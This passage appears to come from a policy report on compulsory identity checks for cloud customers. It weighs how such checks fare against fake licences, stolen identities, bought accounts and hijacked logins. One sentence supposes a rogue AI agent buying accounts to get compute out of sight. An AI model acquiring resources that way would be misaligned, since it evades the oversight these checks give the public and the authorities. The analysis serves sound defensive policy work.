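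Compulsory identity checks would catch most invented people if the provider compared their documents with official records, but would be less effective if it only examined the images. The 2024 proposal let the provider choose between these methods. It also required verification only for foreigners, which gave foreign customers a reason to pose as Americans using fake licences from sites like OnlyFake. Stolen identities would still match official records, so the provider would have to compare faces as well.

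Compulsory identity checks would affect bought accounts the least, because somebody else has already passed the check for the buyer. Sellers could pay real people to open accounts in their own names. Prices would rise, and the police would at least have a real person to question. A rogue AI agent would also have more reason to use these sellers.

A thief who hijacks a customer's account avoids the identity check at sign-up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a "robust criminal market" in stolen cloud logins, often for dormant accounts. Those logins would become more valuable if new accounts were harder to open. A compulsory check would affect bought and stolen accounts much more if providers had to repeat it after sign-up.
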